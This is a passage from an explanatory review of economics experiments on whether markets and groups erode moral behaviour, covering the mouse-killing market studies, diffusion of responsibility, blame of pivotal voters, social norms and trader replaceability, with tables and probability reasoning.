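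In the first group, one person decided for both partners. In the second, both had to accept, so they shared the responsibility. In the third, participants also learned after each offer what their partner had chosen. The fourth group did the same in market terms, with a "buyer" and a "seller" agreeing on a "price".

| Group | Average lowest payment accepted | Refused every offer | Average without those who refused every offer |
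|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | €9.22 | 12.5% | about €5.90 |
| Both must accept | €6.70 | 3.6% | about €5.70 |
| Partner's choices visible | €9.38 | 14.1% | about €5.60 |
| Words of trade added | €5.04 | 4.7% | about €3.70 |

In the first column, shared responsibility appears to lower moral cost, and information about the partner appears to raise it again. But Irlenbusch and Saxler had to assign a price to people who refused every offer, and the 32.50 euros they chose raises the averages considerably. Four of the 32 deciders in the first group refused every offer, compared with two of 56 in the second. Among everyone else, the average payment hardly differs across the first three groups, as the last column shows, and only trade language lowered it noticeably.

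This fits the revised and extended version, which Irlenbusch and Saxler (2019) published as *The role of social information, market framing, and diffusion of responsibility*. The weak effect of shared responsibility in the draft no longer appears in that version. They still find that calling people buyers and sellers makes them more self-interested, and that information about others who behaved responsibly makes them less so.

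That second finding goes against the idea that seeing others trade always makes trading seem normal. The effect presumably depends on what people see and what they learn from it about their own influence. In the draft, Irlenbusch and Saxler describe pairs in which one partner began accepting and the other held out. Someone who has just seen her partner accept knows that the child's meal now depends on her, which means a higher p in the decision rule. Some people responded by refusing. In 5 of the 13 such pairs where partners could see each other's choices, one partner never accepted at any price.

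In the Zurich experiment, Bartling and colleagues described a virtual marketplace in their instructions but avoided the labels "buyer" and "seller". If the language of trade is one way markets change behaviour, they removed some of the influence they were looking for. But sellers in Bonn, who were given the labels, accepted 10 euros or less about as often as traders in Zurich, who were not, accepted 10 francs or less. However, the cut-off of about 10 in both studies could hide an effect of wording, because most of the change in Cologne happened below that amount. A person whose price dropped from 5.60 to 3.70 would have counted as accepting at both prices.

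### When buyers can pay for a harmless product

In all of these experiments, people could avoid the harm only by giving up the money. In many real markets, they can instead pay more for a cleaner product. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created a market in which firms could make a cheap product that lowered a third party's earnings, or spend more on a version that did less harm. Consumers could then choose whether to pay extra for the cleaner version.

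In the Swiss sample, many firms and consumers chose to avoid the harm and kept doing so over time. The responsible product sold at a higher price and reached market shares of up to 50%, according to *Revealing good deeds*, a later study of similar markets. An early version by Bartling and Weber (2013), also titled *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that this behaviour generally persisted when sellers faced stronger competition and when consumers had limited information about the products.

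As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a firm that switches to the cleaner product can still make the sale if someone will pay for it. A trader in a mouse market, however, can behave well only by not trading. The persistence of responsible products is therefore good evidence that competition need not drive out moral concern when customers can reward it, but much weaker evidence about markets where the only responsible choice is to withdraw.

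Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) repeated the Swiss experiment in China, where market participants caused the harm significantly more often than in Switzerland. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for the third party than people who made similar choices individually, outside a market. This difference was much smaller in Switzerland. The study was not designed to identify why the two samples differed, so culture is only one possible explanation.

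Repetition is unlikely to account for this gap. A chart in *Markt macht unfair* (2015), an interview with Bartling in the magazine GDI Impuls, shows the share of fair choices over 24 rounds both inside and outside the market, for each country. Bartling co-authored one study in which market participants behaved worse than individuals and another in which they did not. These results are compatible, since a market with several firms, competing products and posted prices has many features that are missing when two people bargain over 20 francs.

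### Where the dispute stands

Bartling and colleagues accept that some markets may affect morals, and cite the study by Bartling, Weber and Yao as evidence. But they argue that neither the mouse data nor their own support the conclusion Falk and Szech drew, and that economists know less about the question than they had thought. On the two-person market, Bartling and colleagues have the stronger argument. Comparing one private decision with ten rounds of trading cannot isolate the effect of trading, and when they corrected the comparison, the effect largely disappeared.

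Their data still allow for a small effect. Across the two comparisons with equal numbers of rounds, trading raised acceptance by an average of about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. That rules out anything close to the 26 points reported from Bonn, but not an increase of 5 or 10. They also tested only pairs in Zurich, not a larger market like Falk and Szech's, which had 16 traders and visible prices. Ziegler and colleagues later found partial erosion in larger markets even with the number of rounds held equal.

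*Markets and Morality* (2024), an experimental study in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, examines whether market interaction makes people more or less likely to judge an act by its consequences rather than by a moral rule. Researchers cannot detect such a shift from reservation prices, because a dislike of taking part and a concern about the harm both raise them.

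## Group decisions in which one yes is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech put people into groups where a single yes to taking the money killed every mouse. Group members could therefore claim that someone else would do it anyway, an excuse hardly available to the pairs in Bonn and Zurich. They were more willing to take the money than people deciding alone, but most of the mice would have died even if nobody's willingness had changed.

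### Eight people and eight mice

The choice was the same as in 2013, between 10 euros and a mouse's life. In Bonn, 124 people decided alone about one mouse each. Another 128 people formed 16 groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. The members chose at the same time, without communicating. Anyone who chose the money received 10 euros, whatever the others did. All eight mice died if even one member chose the money, and otherwise they all lived.

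Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and all 16 groups lost their mice.

Giving each group eight mice kept the number of mice per person equal, but it also meant that a member whose refusal mattered would save eight mice instead of one. That should have made people in groups more reluctant to say yes, so the comparison probably understates how much the excuse affected them.

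The group of people who decided alone has the same size and acceptance rate as the single-offer group in the 2013 mouse experiment, so the two articles almost certainly share that group. If its members happened to be unusually scrupulous, both articles would overstate their effects. However, the separate price-list group produced a similar result, which suggests that they were not.

### What the rule does by itself

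Suppose people in groups had chosen exactly as people did alone, with 54% refusing. A member's refusal saves the mice only if the seven others also refuse, and the chance of that is

0.54⁷ ≈ 0.013

A member's choice would therefore decide the outcome about once in 75 times. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%, so 99.3% of groups would kill their mice even though most members would have spared a mouse if deciding alone. With the 41.4% refusal rate that Falk and colleagues observed in groups, the figure is 99.9%. On this comparison, the change in people's behaviour added less than one percentage point to the risk that a group would kill its mice.

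The same calculation works for any group of eight whose members choose independently.

| Share who would accept alone | Chance that a given member is pivotal | Chance that the group causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 8% |
| 10% | 48% | 57% |
| 25% | 13% | 90% |
| 46% | 1.3% | 99.3% |

A group can thus be likely to cause harm even when nine in ten of its members would refuse. In Bonn, all 16 groups killed their mice. There would have been roughly an 89% chance of this even if being in a group did not change anyone's behaviour, so the result is not evidence that groups corrupt people.

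This depends on treating the choice about one mouse as the right benchmark. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people would accept 10 euros for the deaths of eight mice if they decided alone. If people in groups chose the same way, about 53% of groups would kill their mice, which leaves a much larger role for the excuse. However, the 8.9% comes from a model fitted to the choices and beliefs of people in groups, and nobody in the experiment faced that choice alone.

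If the rule were changed so that the mice died only when all eight members accepted, and 46% of people were willing to accept, the chance of harm would be 0.46⁸, or about 0.2%. A member's choice would still almost never change the outcome, because it would matter only if the other seven had all accepted. So members' lack of influence does not by itself make harm likely.

### Whether people became more willing

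Acceptance rose from 46.0% to 58.6%, but with samples of this size, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. Falk and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2017 with a different moral choice. Participants could take 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of 120 euros. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups, and every group lost its donation. The effect was larger than with the mice, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. Together, the two results make chance an unlikely explanation.

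To test whether people were responding to their lack of influence, Falk and colleagues asked group members how likely the seven others were to have all refused. With the mice, people who gave higher estimates were much less likely to take the money. The correlation was −0.54, on a scale where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. But participants gave their estimates just after choosing, and people who had taken the money may have assumed that others had done the same.

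Group members may also have played down their influence to justify themselves. Falk and colleagues checked for this by paying 87 outsiders for accurate estimates of the same probability in the charity experiment. On average, the outsiders thought members had slightly less influence than members did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So members did not generally understate their influence to excuse themselves.

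Participants in the charity experiment greatly overestimated their influence, so the excuse that someone else would do it anyway was truer than most of them realised. Given how people chose, the chance that seven others would all refuse the money was about 0.2%, and almost everyone put it higher. Yet they were fairly accurate about how many of the seven would take it. Their mistake seems to have been in the arithmetic, perhaps because an average of four selfish choices out of seven does not make it obvious how rarely there will be none.

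More accurate beliefs would probably have led to more selfish choices. Falk and colleagues calculate that, with experience, nearly everyone in a group of eight who weighs consequences would end up taking the money, which is the model's only equilibrium for a group that size. For a group of three responsible for the same eight mice, the model has three equilibria, in which 14%, 66% or 86% of people take the money, depending on what members expect of one another. In the model, the average member's moral cost for eight dead mice is about 71 euros, far more than the 10 euros anyone could earn, so by their own standards people lost heavily.

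The charity experiment offers some evidence of this learning. In a surprise second round, after members had learned that their group's donation was lost, acceptance rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people deciding alone. People whose estimate of their own influence had fallen were more likely to take the money. They may also have felt it was unfair to go without the money when others had taken it.

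A version in which people chose in turn separates the effects better. In 30 groups, each member saw the earlier choices before deciding. The reported totals imply that, in the first round, 28 of the 87 people who found the donation intact took the money, or 32%. That is slightly below the share among people deciding alone, so people whose refusal could still matter were no more selfish in groups. Even so, 28 of the 30 donations were lost. Once someone had cancelled the donation, 145 of the remaining 153 people took the money, which raised the overall acceptance rate to 72.1% without further harming the charity.

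In the simultaneous mouse groups, 17.9% of those who were certain that they were not pivotal still turned down the money. Under the decision rule given earlier, their cost of taking part was more than 10 euros. Only 5.2% refused after seeing that the donation was already lost, so a firm rule against taking part seems to have been uncommon, at least for this harm.

### When one good act is enough

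Many situations have the opposite rule: one person's good deed is enough to help the third party. For example, one witness can report misconduct, and one bystander can call an ambulance. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) examines when a group does worse than one person under this rule. In the experiment, 378 participants in Hamburg decided, alone or in groups of two or three, whether to pay 3 euros so that a recipient would get 5. The recipient got the same 5 euros however many people paid.

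Individuals were again less generous in groups. Over all the rounds, they paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes. But if their choices were independent, at least one person would have paid in about 68% of pairs and 74% of threes, so the recipient would have been better off with a group.

Campos-Mercade then found that people in groups were less likely to pay when they had more reason to think someone else would. Participants who had paid when alone were randomly assigned to a pool of six in which most others had also paid or to one in which most had not, and they were told how many had. When they next decided alone, about 85% paid in either pool. In pairs, 69% of those in the less generous pool paid, compared with 52% in the more generous one. In groups of three, the figures were 60% and 40%.

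This is cleaner evidence about influence than the stated beliefs in Bonn, because group members were assigned at random and did not affect what people chose when deciding alone. It also shows that being grouped with generous people can have opposite effects. Confidence in the others makes refusing the selfish option more worthwhile when one selfish choice would ruin the outcome, but it gives people a reason to leave the generous choice to someone else when only one is needed.

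Whether the group or the individual does better therefore depends on how many people would act alone. Campos-Mercade compared 80 earlier studies of bystanders and found that a lone bystander was more likely to help than a group in 32 and less likely in 48. The lone bystander became more likely to help than the group when roughly 80% of people would help by themselves.

Other evidence also suggests that groups do not always affect individual conduct in the same way. In *Endogenous group formation and responsibility diffusion*, Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020) studied votes in which a group had to be unanimous to depart from a preset outcome, so one vote was enough to keep that outcome, whether it was selfish or fair. They found that people in assigned groups did use one another to avoid responsibility, but less so as they repeated the decision. In the charity experiment, by contrast, selfishness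 increased in the second round. However, Falk and colleagues repeated the choice only once, and after telling nearly everyone that refusing had been futile.

Brütt and colleagues also let people choose whether to join a group. Some joined to spread the responsibility, and others to promote generous choices. Real committees and companies choose their members, and people choose whether to join them, so experiments with random groups may miss part of what happens in real ones. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (2022) reports that groups and individuals did not differ in how they shared money, and that people who had been in a group were more generous afterwards.

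### Whether others accept the excuse

An excuse is more useful if other people believe it. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, tested whether they do. Three people voted in turn on whether to share money equally with three recipients or keep most of it, with the majority deciding. The recipients could then pay to punish individual voters by reducing their earnings. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment in Hamburg with 270 participants and several changes. In Kraus's version, an equal split gave everyone five points, while an unequal one gave each voter nine and each recipient one.

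The table shows the average number of points that recipients took from the first, second and third voter when the unequal split won.

| Votes in order | Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy | Kraus |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.87 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | 2.00, 2.02, 0.09 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | 2.67, 0.13, 2.01 |
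| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | 0.00, 2.64, 1.58 |

The third voter in the top row has the excuse that two votes had already decided the outcome. In the original experiment, recipients took 0.86 points from this voter, less than half of what they took from the second voter, who had cast the deciding vote. But they took only 0.26 points from a third voter who chose the equal split when it was too late to change the outcome, so the excuse reduced the blame without removing it. Kraus's figures for the third voter are similar, but only five of the 270 group votes went this way, too few to show much.

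The studies differ on which voter recipients punished most. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy found that it was the pivotal voter. Their data also suggest that some voters tried to avoid being pivotal by voting in a way that left the decision to someone later. In Kraus's experiment, recipients took an average of 2.30 points from the first person to vote for the unequal split and 1.82 from the pivotal voter.

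In Kraus's data, pivotal voters still received about one extra point of punishment when the other reasons for punishment were held constant, compared with 1.2 in the original. But Kraus did not reproduce the finding that being pivotal mattered more than the other reasons. This may be because, in Kraus's design, one of the two splits was preselected and took effect if a voter did nothing. When the unequal split was preselected, recipients blamed the pivotal voter considerably less, perhaps because that voter had merely let it stand. When the equal split was preselected, the gap between the first and the pivotal voter was small enough to be due to chance.

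Selfish outcomes were also much rarer in Hamburg, at 20% of group votes compared with 67% in the original. Where sharing is common, the first person to break with it may attract more anger than someone who does what most people do. Kraus changed several features at once, including how participants got their roles and how recipients stated their punishments, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which change mattered.

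Research in psychology supports both patterns. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) varied how many replacements a person had and how likely each was to be available. In three experiments, observers held a person more responsible when that person was harder to replace. The researchers later corrected the article because they had not randomly assigned participants to scenarios about people or objects. This weakens comparisons between the two kinds of scenario more than it weakens the finding about replaceability, which appeared in both.

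In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) found that observers assign more responsibility to people who can influence others, especially if those people know they can. This fits how Kraus's recipients blamed the first selfish voter. It may also help explain why people who chose first in the charity experiment were initially about as restrained as people deciding alone, since the first person to cancel the donation cannot point to someone who has already done it.

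### Shared responsibility in bribery

People can share responsibility for a harm even when each of them could prevent it. A bribe, for example, requires one person to offer it and an official to accept it. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared accepting a bribe with embezzling money in two games. Each of three players started with 100 points. If a citizen offered a bribe and the official accepted it, both ended with 120 points and the third player with 60. In the embezzlement game, the official could produce the same payoffs alone.

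Of the 174 participants in Nottingham, who made both decisions, 59% would accept a bribe if offered one and 50% would embezzle. Sharing the decision seems to have made participants more willing to take part. Lack of influence cannot explain the difference, because an official who is offered a bribe can be certain of preventing the harm by refusing, just as an official deciding alone can.

Verbel attributes this to a weaker sense of responsibility, but officials may have wanted to return the citizen's favour, or found it easier to go along with a request than to start something themselves. A separate group of 45 people rated both acts as very inappropriate, with little difference between them, so the gap probably does not reflect a belief that bribery is more acceptable.

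The effect was modest, and how the harm was distributed mattered about as much. When embezzling took 10 points from each of two other people, instead of taking 40 from one and giving 20 to the other, 60% were willing to embezzle. Irlenbusch and Saxler's final article on the school-meal experiment no longer reported an effect of shared responsibility.

Results on bribery by groups are also mixed. Verbel cites two studies, by Schikora (2011) and by Frank and colleagues (2015), in which groups engaged in more bribery than individuals. But when Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people decide together whether to offer a bribe, they found no effect in one-shot decisions and less corruption in repeated ones.

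## When a clear social norm blocks the excuse

In the Bonn groups, people were more willing to take the money when someone else was likely to kill the mice anyway. Bartling and Özdemir tested whether this excuse still works when people agree that the selfish act is wrong. In a series of experiments, they varied whether someone else could make the selfish choice if the participant didn't, and asked participants how others would judge that choice. Having a replacement made participants more selfish when people had no shared view of the act, but made no clear difference when people condemned it. Whether the norm caused this contrast is much less certain, because the games also differed in other ways.

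### Three kinds of game

*Morals & Markets* (Schulz, 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, describes each experiment in the 2017 working paper. In the donation game, a player could take some money or pass it up so that a charity received three times as much. One version had a single player. The other had three players, two of whom could replace the first player's decision with their own.

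In the take game, up to three players could, in turn, take money from another player. If the first left the money alone, the next could take it. Bartling and Özdemir also ran a variant in which the victim could retaliate, leaving the taker with a net loss.

The third game was an ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, either split a sum equally or made an unfair offer. Up to three responders then decided in turn whether to accept, and if all of them refused, nobody received anything.

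| Game | Selfish act | Who loses by it | Did people condemn it? | Effect of adding replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Keeping money that would be tripled for charity | The charity | Yes | No significant difference |
| Take, with or without retaliation | Taking another player's money | That player | Yes | No significant difference |
| Ultimatum | Accepting an unfair offer | Nobody, if the alternative is that all get nothing | No agreed view | More acceptance |

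To measure the norm, Bartling and Özdemir asked participants how they thought most others would rate the behaviour. In the donation game, participants expected others to call taking the money inappropriate whether or not a replacement was available.

Victims in the take game also rejected the excuse, punishing takers whether or not someone else could have taken the money. In the voting experiment by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, recipients were easier on a selfish voter when two earlier votes had already decided the outcome. That voter changed nothing, whereas a taker causes the loss, even if the next player might have caused it instead. People may excuse someone for contributing to a harm that is already settled but still blame someone for causing a harm that was only likely to happen anyway.

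### What a missing effect can show

Schulz reports that the differences in the donation and take games were not significant, but does not give their size. An effect may still exist, though the study is less likely to have missed it if many people took part. Bartling (2015) describes the study as large-scale in *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, the abstract of a talk on the project, but even fairly large experiments can miss moderate effects.

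Suppose that 40% of people take the money when deciding alone, that having a replacement raises this to 50%, and that each version of the game has 100 deciders. The difference would be statistically significant in only about three in ten experiments of that size. Raising that to four in five would require nearly 400 deciders in each version.

Bartling and Özdemir have more than one null result, which strengthens their case against a large effect. In the charity experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech, being in a group of eight raised the share of selfish choices by about 19 percentage points. With 100 deciders per version, the chance that three independent comparisons would all miss an effect of that size is less than 2%, but the chance that they would all miss a 10-point effect is about a third.

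To show that the excuse works better without a clear norm, researchers also have to test directly whether its effect differs between games. Finding a significant effect in one game but not in another is not enough. With 100 deciders per version, a rise of 15 points would be significant and a rise of 7 points would not, yet the 8-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Schulz concludes that the replacement excuse cannot be cited as a reason for moral decay when people agree about what is right. This conclusion is too strong, because a series of non-significant differences can make a large effect unlikely but cannot show that there is no effect.

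### Why the unfair offer is a poor comparison

The bigger problem is that the ultimatum game differs from the others in much more than its norm. Taking money from a charity or another player harms someone. A person who accepts an unfair offer gets less than an equal share, but leaves nobody with less money than if everyone had refused.

A responder who turns down an unfair offer presumably has a different reason, which is to stop the proposer from profiting. Refusing always achieves this if she is the only responder, but if two others can accept after her, she may give up her share and see the proposer profit anyway. In the decision rule, her k, the cost of taking part, is close to zero, and h is what she would pay to deny the proposer the money. Her choice therefore depends almost entirely on p, the chance that refusing works.

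Such a person can no longer punish the proposer, so one would expect her to accept more often even without an excuse to ease her conscience, whatever people think of the morality of accepting. Ziegler and colleagues cite similar results from earlier experiments, published in 1991, 1992 and 2009, in which several people competed on one side of an ultimatum game and that side ended up with almost nothing.

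The three games do not separate the effect of a norm from the effect of having a victim. Replacements may matter less whenever a choice harms someone, even if people disagree about whether the choice is wrong. A cleaner test would keep the players, payoffs and harm the same and change only what participants believe others approve of. Researchers could show each group a different sample of real earlier ratings.

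### Two ways a norm could weaken the excuse

If the norm made the difference, it may have done so by making people care less about outcomes. Bartling proposed in 2015 that participants behave as if they attend only to their own conduct when a clear norm exists. Without one, they seem to base their choices on the outcome. Philosophers call the first attitude deontological, and the excuse does not persuade people who hold it.

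In the decision rule, such a norm raises k. The person in the earlier example, with k = 4 and h = 12, took the 10 when p was below 0.5. If a norm raised her k to 11, she would refuse the 10 at any p.

But the protection depends on how much money is at stake. If she could earn 15 instead of 10, she would accept whenever she thought refusing had less than a one-in-three chance of preventing the harm. A norm that blocks the excuse in a laboratory game might therefore not block it when the reward is larger. Only someone whose k exceeds any possible payment would always refuse, and the experiments cannot show that anyone's k is that high.

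A norm could also work through p, and then people might still care about outcomes. If most people follow the norm, a replacement is less likely to do the harm. Suppose three players have the chance to take the money in turn, and each of the later two would take it with probability t. The first player's refusal prevents the harm only if both of them also refuse, which has a probability of

(1 − t)²

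If t is 20% because most people think that taking is wrong, p is 0.64, but if t is 70%, p is only 0.09. The person with k = 4 and h = 12 would refuse the 10 in the first case. Her conscience is the same in the second, but she would accept because someone else would probably take anyway.

These explanations predict different behaviour when people condemn an act but also expect others to do it. People should still refuse if the norm works through k, but give in if it works through p. The charity experiment by Falk and colleagues comes close to this situation. Raters in Zurich almost universally disapproved of a similar choice, yet members of groups of eight gave in more often than people deciding alone. The donation and take games had only two possible replacements, so the chance that both would refuse may have been large enough to make refusing seem worthwhile.

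The order of moves may also matter. When people in the charity experiment chose in turn, the possibility that someone later would cancel the donation did not make them more selfish, much as in the take game. But once the donation was lost, almost everyone took the money. Perhaps people mainly want to avoid causing the harm themselves, and feel free to profit after somebody else has caused it.

*If I don't buy it, someone else will*, an experimental paper on consumers, similarly concludes from research outside markets that the strength of the excuse depends on both norms and people's beliefs about their own influence. A norm is not always enough, since Ziegler and colleagues later found heavy trading in markets where the traders themselves considered it inappropriate.

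Bartling and Özdemir also later stated their conclusion more cautiously. In their 2017 working paper, they wrote that people "do not employ" the excuse if a norm classifies the selfish act as immoral. In their 2023 journal article, they call their data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. The later wording describes what these games can establish more accurately, because it no longer implies that the effect disappears or that the experiments prove the norm responsible.

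### Norms in a market of 600 people

Bartling and Özdemir's games involved at most a few people making the selfish choice. In *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021) studied norms in much larger markets, with members of the German public instead of the usual students. They recruited 2,576 people from the customer panel of a shopping rebate programme and ran the experiment online in late 2018. The *Journal of Public Economics* published a version in 2022.

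Each market had about 300 sellers, each with one coupon, and about 300 buyers. If a coupon went unsold, the researchers gave UNICEF 18 euros, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If it sold, the seller received the market price, the buyer received 18 euros minus that price, and UNICEF received nothing. Participants decided once whether to enter the market and, if so, what price to offer or demand.

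As in the larger mouse market, sellers outnumbered buyers, so a seller who stayed out could not be sure of reducing the total harm. Even so, only 39% of people entered the market in the basic version, and the rest gave up any chance of a profit. Riehm and colleagues did not vary how replaceable the traders were, so their experiment does not show how many more would have refused if they had been certain to make a difference.

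Some people may have stayed out for reasons other than morality. Entering meant working out an offer in an unfamiliar market, and 14.7% of all participants answered a question about its rules incorrectly. Riehm and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded these people. But they did not run a version in which trading was harmless, which would have shown how many people would stay out of such a market for other reasons.

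Some evidence suggests that morals played a part. Women and older people entered less often, as did people who described themselves as altruistic or said they cared about ethical consumption. Education and income were not reliably related to the decision.

The norm against trading was not especially clear, though. After making their decisions, participants rated how immoral it was to trade, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average was 3.63 for buyers and 3.99 for sellers, around the middle of the scale. Participants gave their own opinions, not guesses about what others would say, so these ratings are not directly comparable with those in the other experiments. Still, they suggest that many people will refuse to take part in a harm even without overwhelming agreement that it is wrong.

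### Paying to punish traders

In a second version, Riehm and colleagues assigned an observer to every trader. The observer had 3 euros to keep or spend on punishment, and each euro spent took 3 euros from the trader if a trade went through. Most observers were willing to pay, although they had nothing to gain from it.

The threat lowered entry from 39% to 33%. Sellers' entry rate fell from about 40% to 29%, while buyers' hardly changed. This may be because participants considered selling more immoral than buying, so sellers expected harsher treatment. Sellers who entered the basic market also demanded more for themselves than buyers did, an average of 10.46 euros compared with 8.45. They may have felt more guilt, or simply been reluctant to part with something they already owned.

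The replacement excuse did not protect traders from this kind of punishment, because the observer fined them for trading regardless of what other traders would have done. In the decision rule, an expected fine adds to k and is just as large when p is zero. A person who doesn't care about the norm may therefore still follow it if enough other people are prepared to enforce it. But the modest effect here suggests that most people willing to trade either did not expect a large fine or thought the profit was worth the risk.

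### Waiting for others to refuse

In the third version, traders could enter unconditionally, stay out unconditionally, or choose a threshold, such as 60%, and stay out only if at least that share of the other participants also stayed out. About 23% chose a threshold, 24% entered unconditionally, and 52% stayed out unconditionally.

The thresholds produced a chain reaction. The 52% who refused outright were enough to keep out everyone with a threshold of 50% or less, about half of the conditional traders. That raised the share staying out to roughly 63%, enough to keep out those with a threshold of 60%. In the end 75% stayed out, including nearly all the conditional traders.

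The share refusing outright was 9 points lower than in the basic market, and the share entering outright was 15 points lower. Because Riehm and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random, this suggests that most conditional traders would have entered if they could not have set a threshold. Yet 61% of people in the basic market stayed out, enough to meet about three quarters of the thresholds that conditional traders chose. Some people in the basic market therefore probably traded because they underestimated how many others would refuse. Offering the third option may also have encouraged people to think that others' choices should matter.

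Riehm and colleagues' interpretation is that people who enter conditionally want to follow the social norm but are unsure what it is, so they treat the number of refusals as evidence about whether trading is wrong. But someone who relies on the replacement excuse could make the same choice, because she may think that her refusal is pointless unless many others refuse too. So could someone who is willing to make a sacrifice but resents making it while others profit. The thresholds show that about a quarter of traders respond to what others do, but not which of these reasons they have.

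Whatever the reason, conditional traders can strengthen restraint or weaken it. If only 25% of participants had refused outright, at most 48% would have stayed out, counting every conditional trader. No threshold of 50% or more could then have been met, so at least three quarters of the conditional traders would have entered. The outcome for UNICEF therefore depended heavily on how many people were prepared to refuse without knowing what anyone else would do.

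## Markets in which no single trader can prevent the harm

In most earlier market experiments, a participant could make only one trade per round, so refusing to trade often reduced the harm. Real sellers usually have more to sell, and an airline or arms manufacturer can often serve customers a competitor turned away. Ziegler and colleagues built a laboratory market of this kind in Amsterdam and compared it with markets in which refusing could still reduce the harm. When anyone could take over anyone else's trades, participants traded about as much as people who did not care about the harm at all, although they still considered the trades inappropriate.

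### Ten traders and a shrinking gain

Each market had five buyers and five sellers, who traded fictitious goods anonymously by computer. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate two people against measles, and traders saw an on-screen reminder of this each time. Buyers and sellers took turns making offers and had 14 seconds per turn. If several people made or accepted the best offer, the computer chose one buyer and one seller at random, so speed gave no advantage.

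The sum that a buyer and seller could divide depended only on how many trades had already taken place in the market. In the smallest market, the first trade was worth €3.80 to the pair, and the next four were worth €2.40, €0.60, €0.40 and €0.20. The larger markets had three trades at each of these values. Everyone faced the same sums, so differences in profit could not explain why some people traded and others did not.

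The early trades are fairly easy to defend, because the traders gained more than UNICEF lost. In a larger market, the first six trades earned the traders €18.60 and cost UNICEF €9. The other nine earned them €3.60 and cost UNICEF €13.50.

Ziegler and colleagues ran three versions of the market with 100 participants each. Traders could make one trade per period in the first version, three in the second, and as many as they liked in the third. If one seller refuses to trade and everyone else trades as much as possible, the one-unit market loses one of its five trades and the three-unit market loses three of its fifteen. The unlimited market loses none, because the other four sellers can supply everything. The decision rule's p, the chance that refusing prevents the harm, is therefore close to one in the limited markets and close to zero in the unlimited one.

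Every group made all the possible trades in a practice period in which trading harmed nobody. Four periods with real donations followed.

| Limit per trader | Possible trades per period | Share of them made | Traders who tried to make a 20-cent trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| None | 15 | 99.0% | 83% |

The difference between the two limited markets could easily be due to chance. In the unlimited markets, participants made all but about six of the 600 possible trades, which is statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish traders would do.

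The last column exaggerates the contrast between the markets. By the time a one-unit market reached its 20-cent trade, four buyers and four sellers had already made their only trade, so at most two of the ten people could still try to make it. In a three-unit market, at most six could. Many of these markets also stopped before reaching that trade.

Only 9% of the participants in the unlimited market would cancel a donation for 20 cents when deciding alone, but 83% of the same participants tried to trade in the market when two people had to share 20 cents.

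If refusing would have changed nothing, only k, the cost of taking part, could have deterred these traders, so k must have been below 20 cents for at least 83% of them. Across the whole study, people deciding alone demanded an average of €1.42 to cancel a donation. Unless the market also lowered k, nearly all of their reluctance therefore seems to have depended on being able to prevent the harm.

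### Trading against repetition, again

The one-unit market is also relevant to the dispute over the mouse experiment. In the Zurich replication, trading made almost no difference when people deciding alone made as many choices as the traders. In Amsterdam, 81 people filled in price lists over four periods, the same number as in the trading. The table shows the shares of people who cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less.

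| Setting | In the first period | At least once in four periods |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 49.4% | 59.3% |
| One-unit market | 62.0% | 89.0% |

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that even one-unit markets partly erode morals. The first-period gap of 12.6 points is weak evidence for this, because the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 27 points. Bartling and colleagues' Zurich data were consistent with an effect of up to about 12 points, so the two studies may not disagree much.

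Chance cannot explain the gap of almost 30 points over four periods, but the way Ziegler and colleagues counted probably enlarged it. Two traders who split the first €3.80 equally get €1.90 each, so they do not count as having accepted €1.50 or less, even if they would have. If one of them makes a 40-cent trade in a later period, she counts from then on, although her willingness may not have changed. People filling in a price list answer for every sum each time, and their answers in Amsterdam hardly changed from one period to the next. The share who had accepted at least once was therefore likely to grow faster in the market. For the same reason, the market's first-period figure may leave out some willing traders, so the true gap in that period could be larger than it looks.

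A trader who refused a deal could also disappoint a partner, whereas in Amsterdam, though not in Zurich, someone deciding alone affected only herself and UNICEF. Some of the extra trade may therefore reflect kindness to a partner. In a 2022 version of the study, Ziegler and colleagues defend the simpler choice by arguing that people have clearer moral views about it, which is a good reason to use it for measuring norms but does not rule out this explanation. Another difference is that the traders had just practised in a market where trading was harmless.

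The comparison between the limited and unlimited markets is the more convincing part of the study. These problems do not affect it, since all of those traders had partners and the same practice.

### A few unscrupulous traders or many replaceable ones

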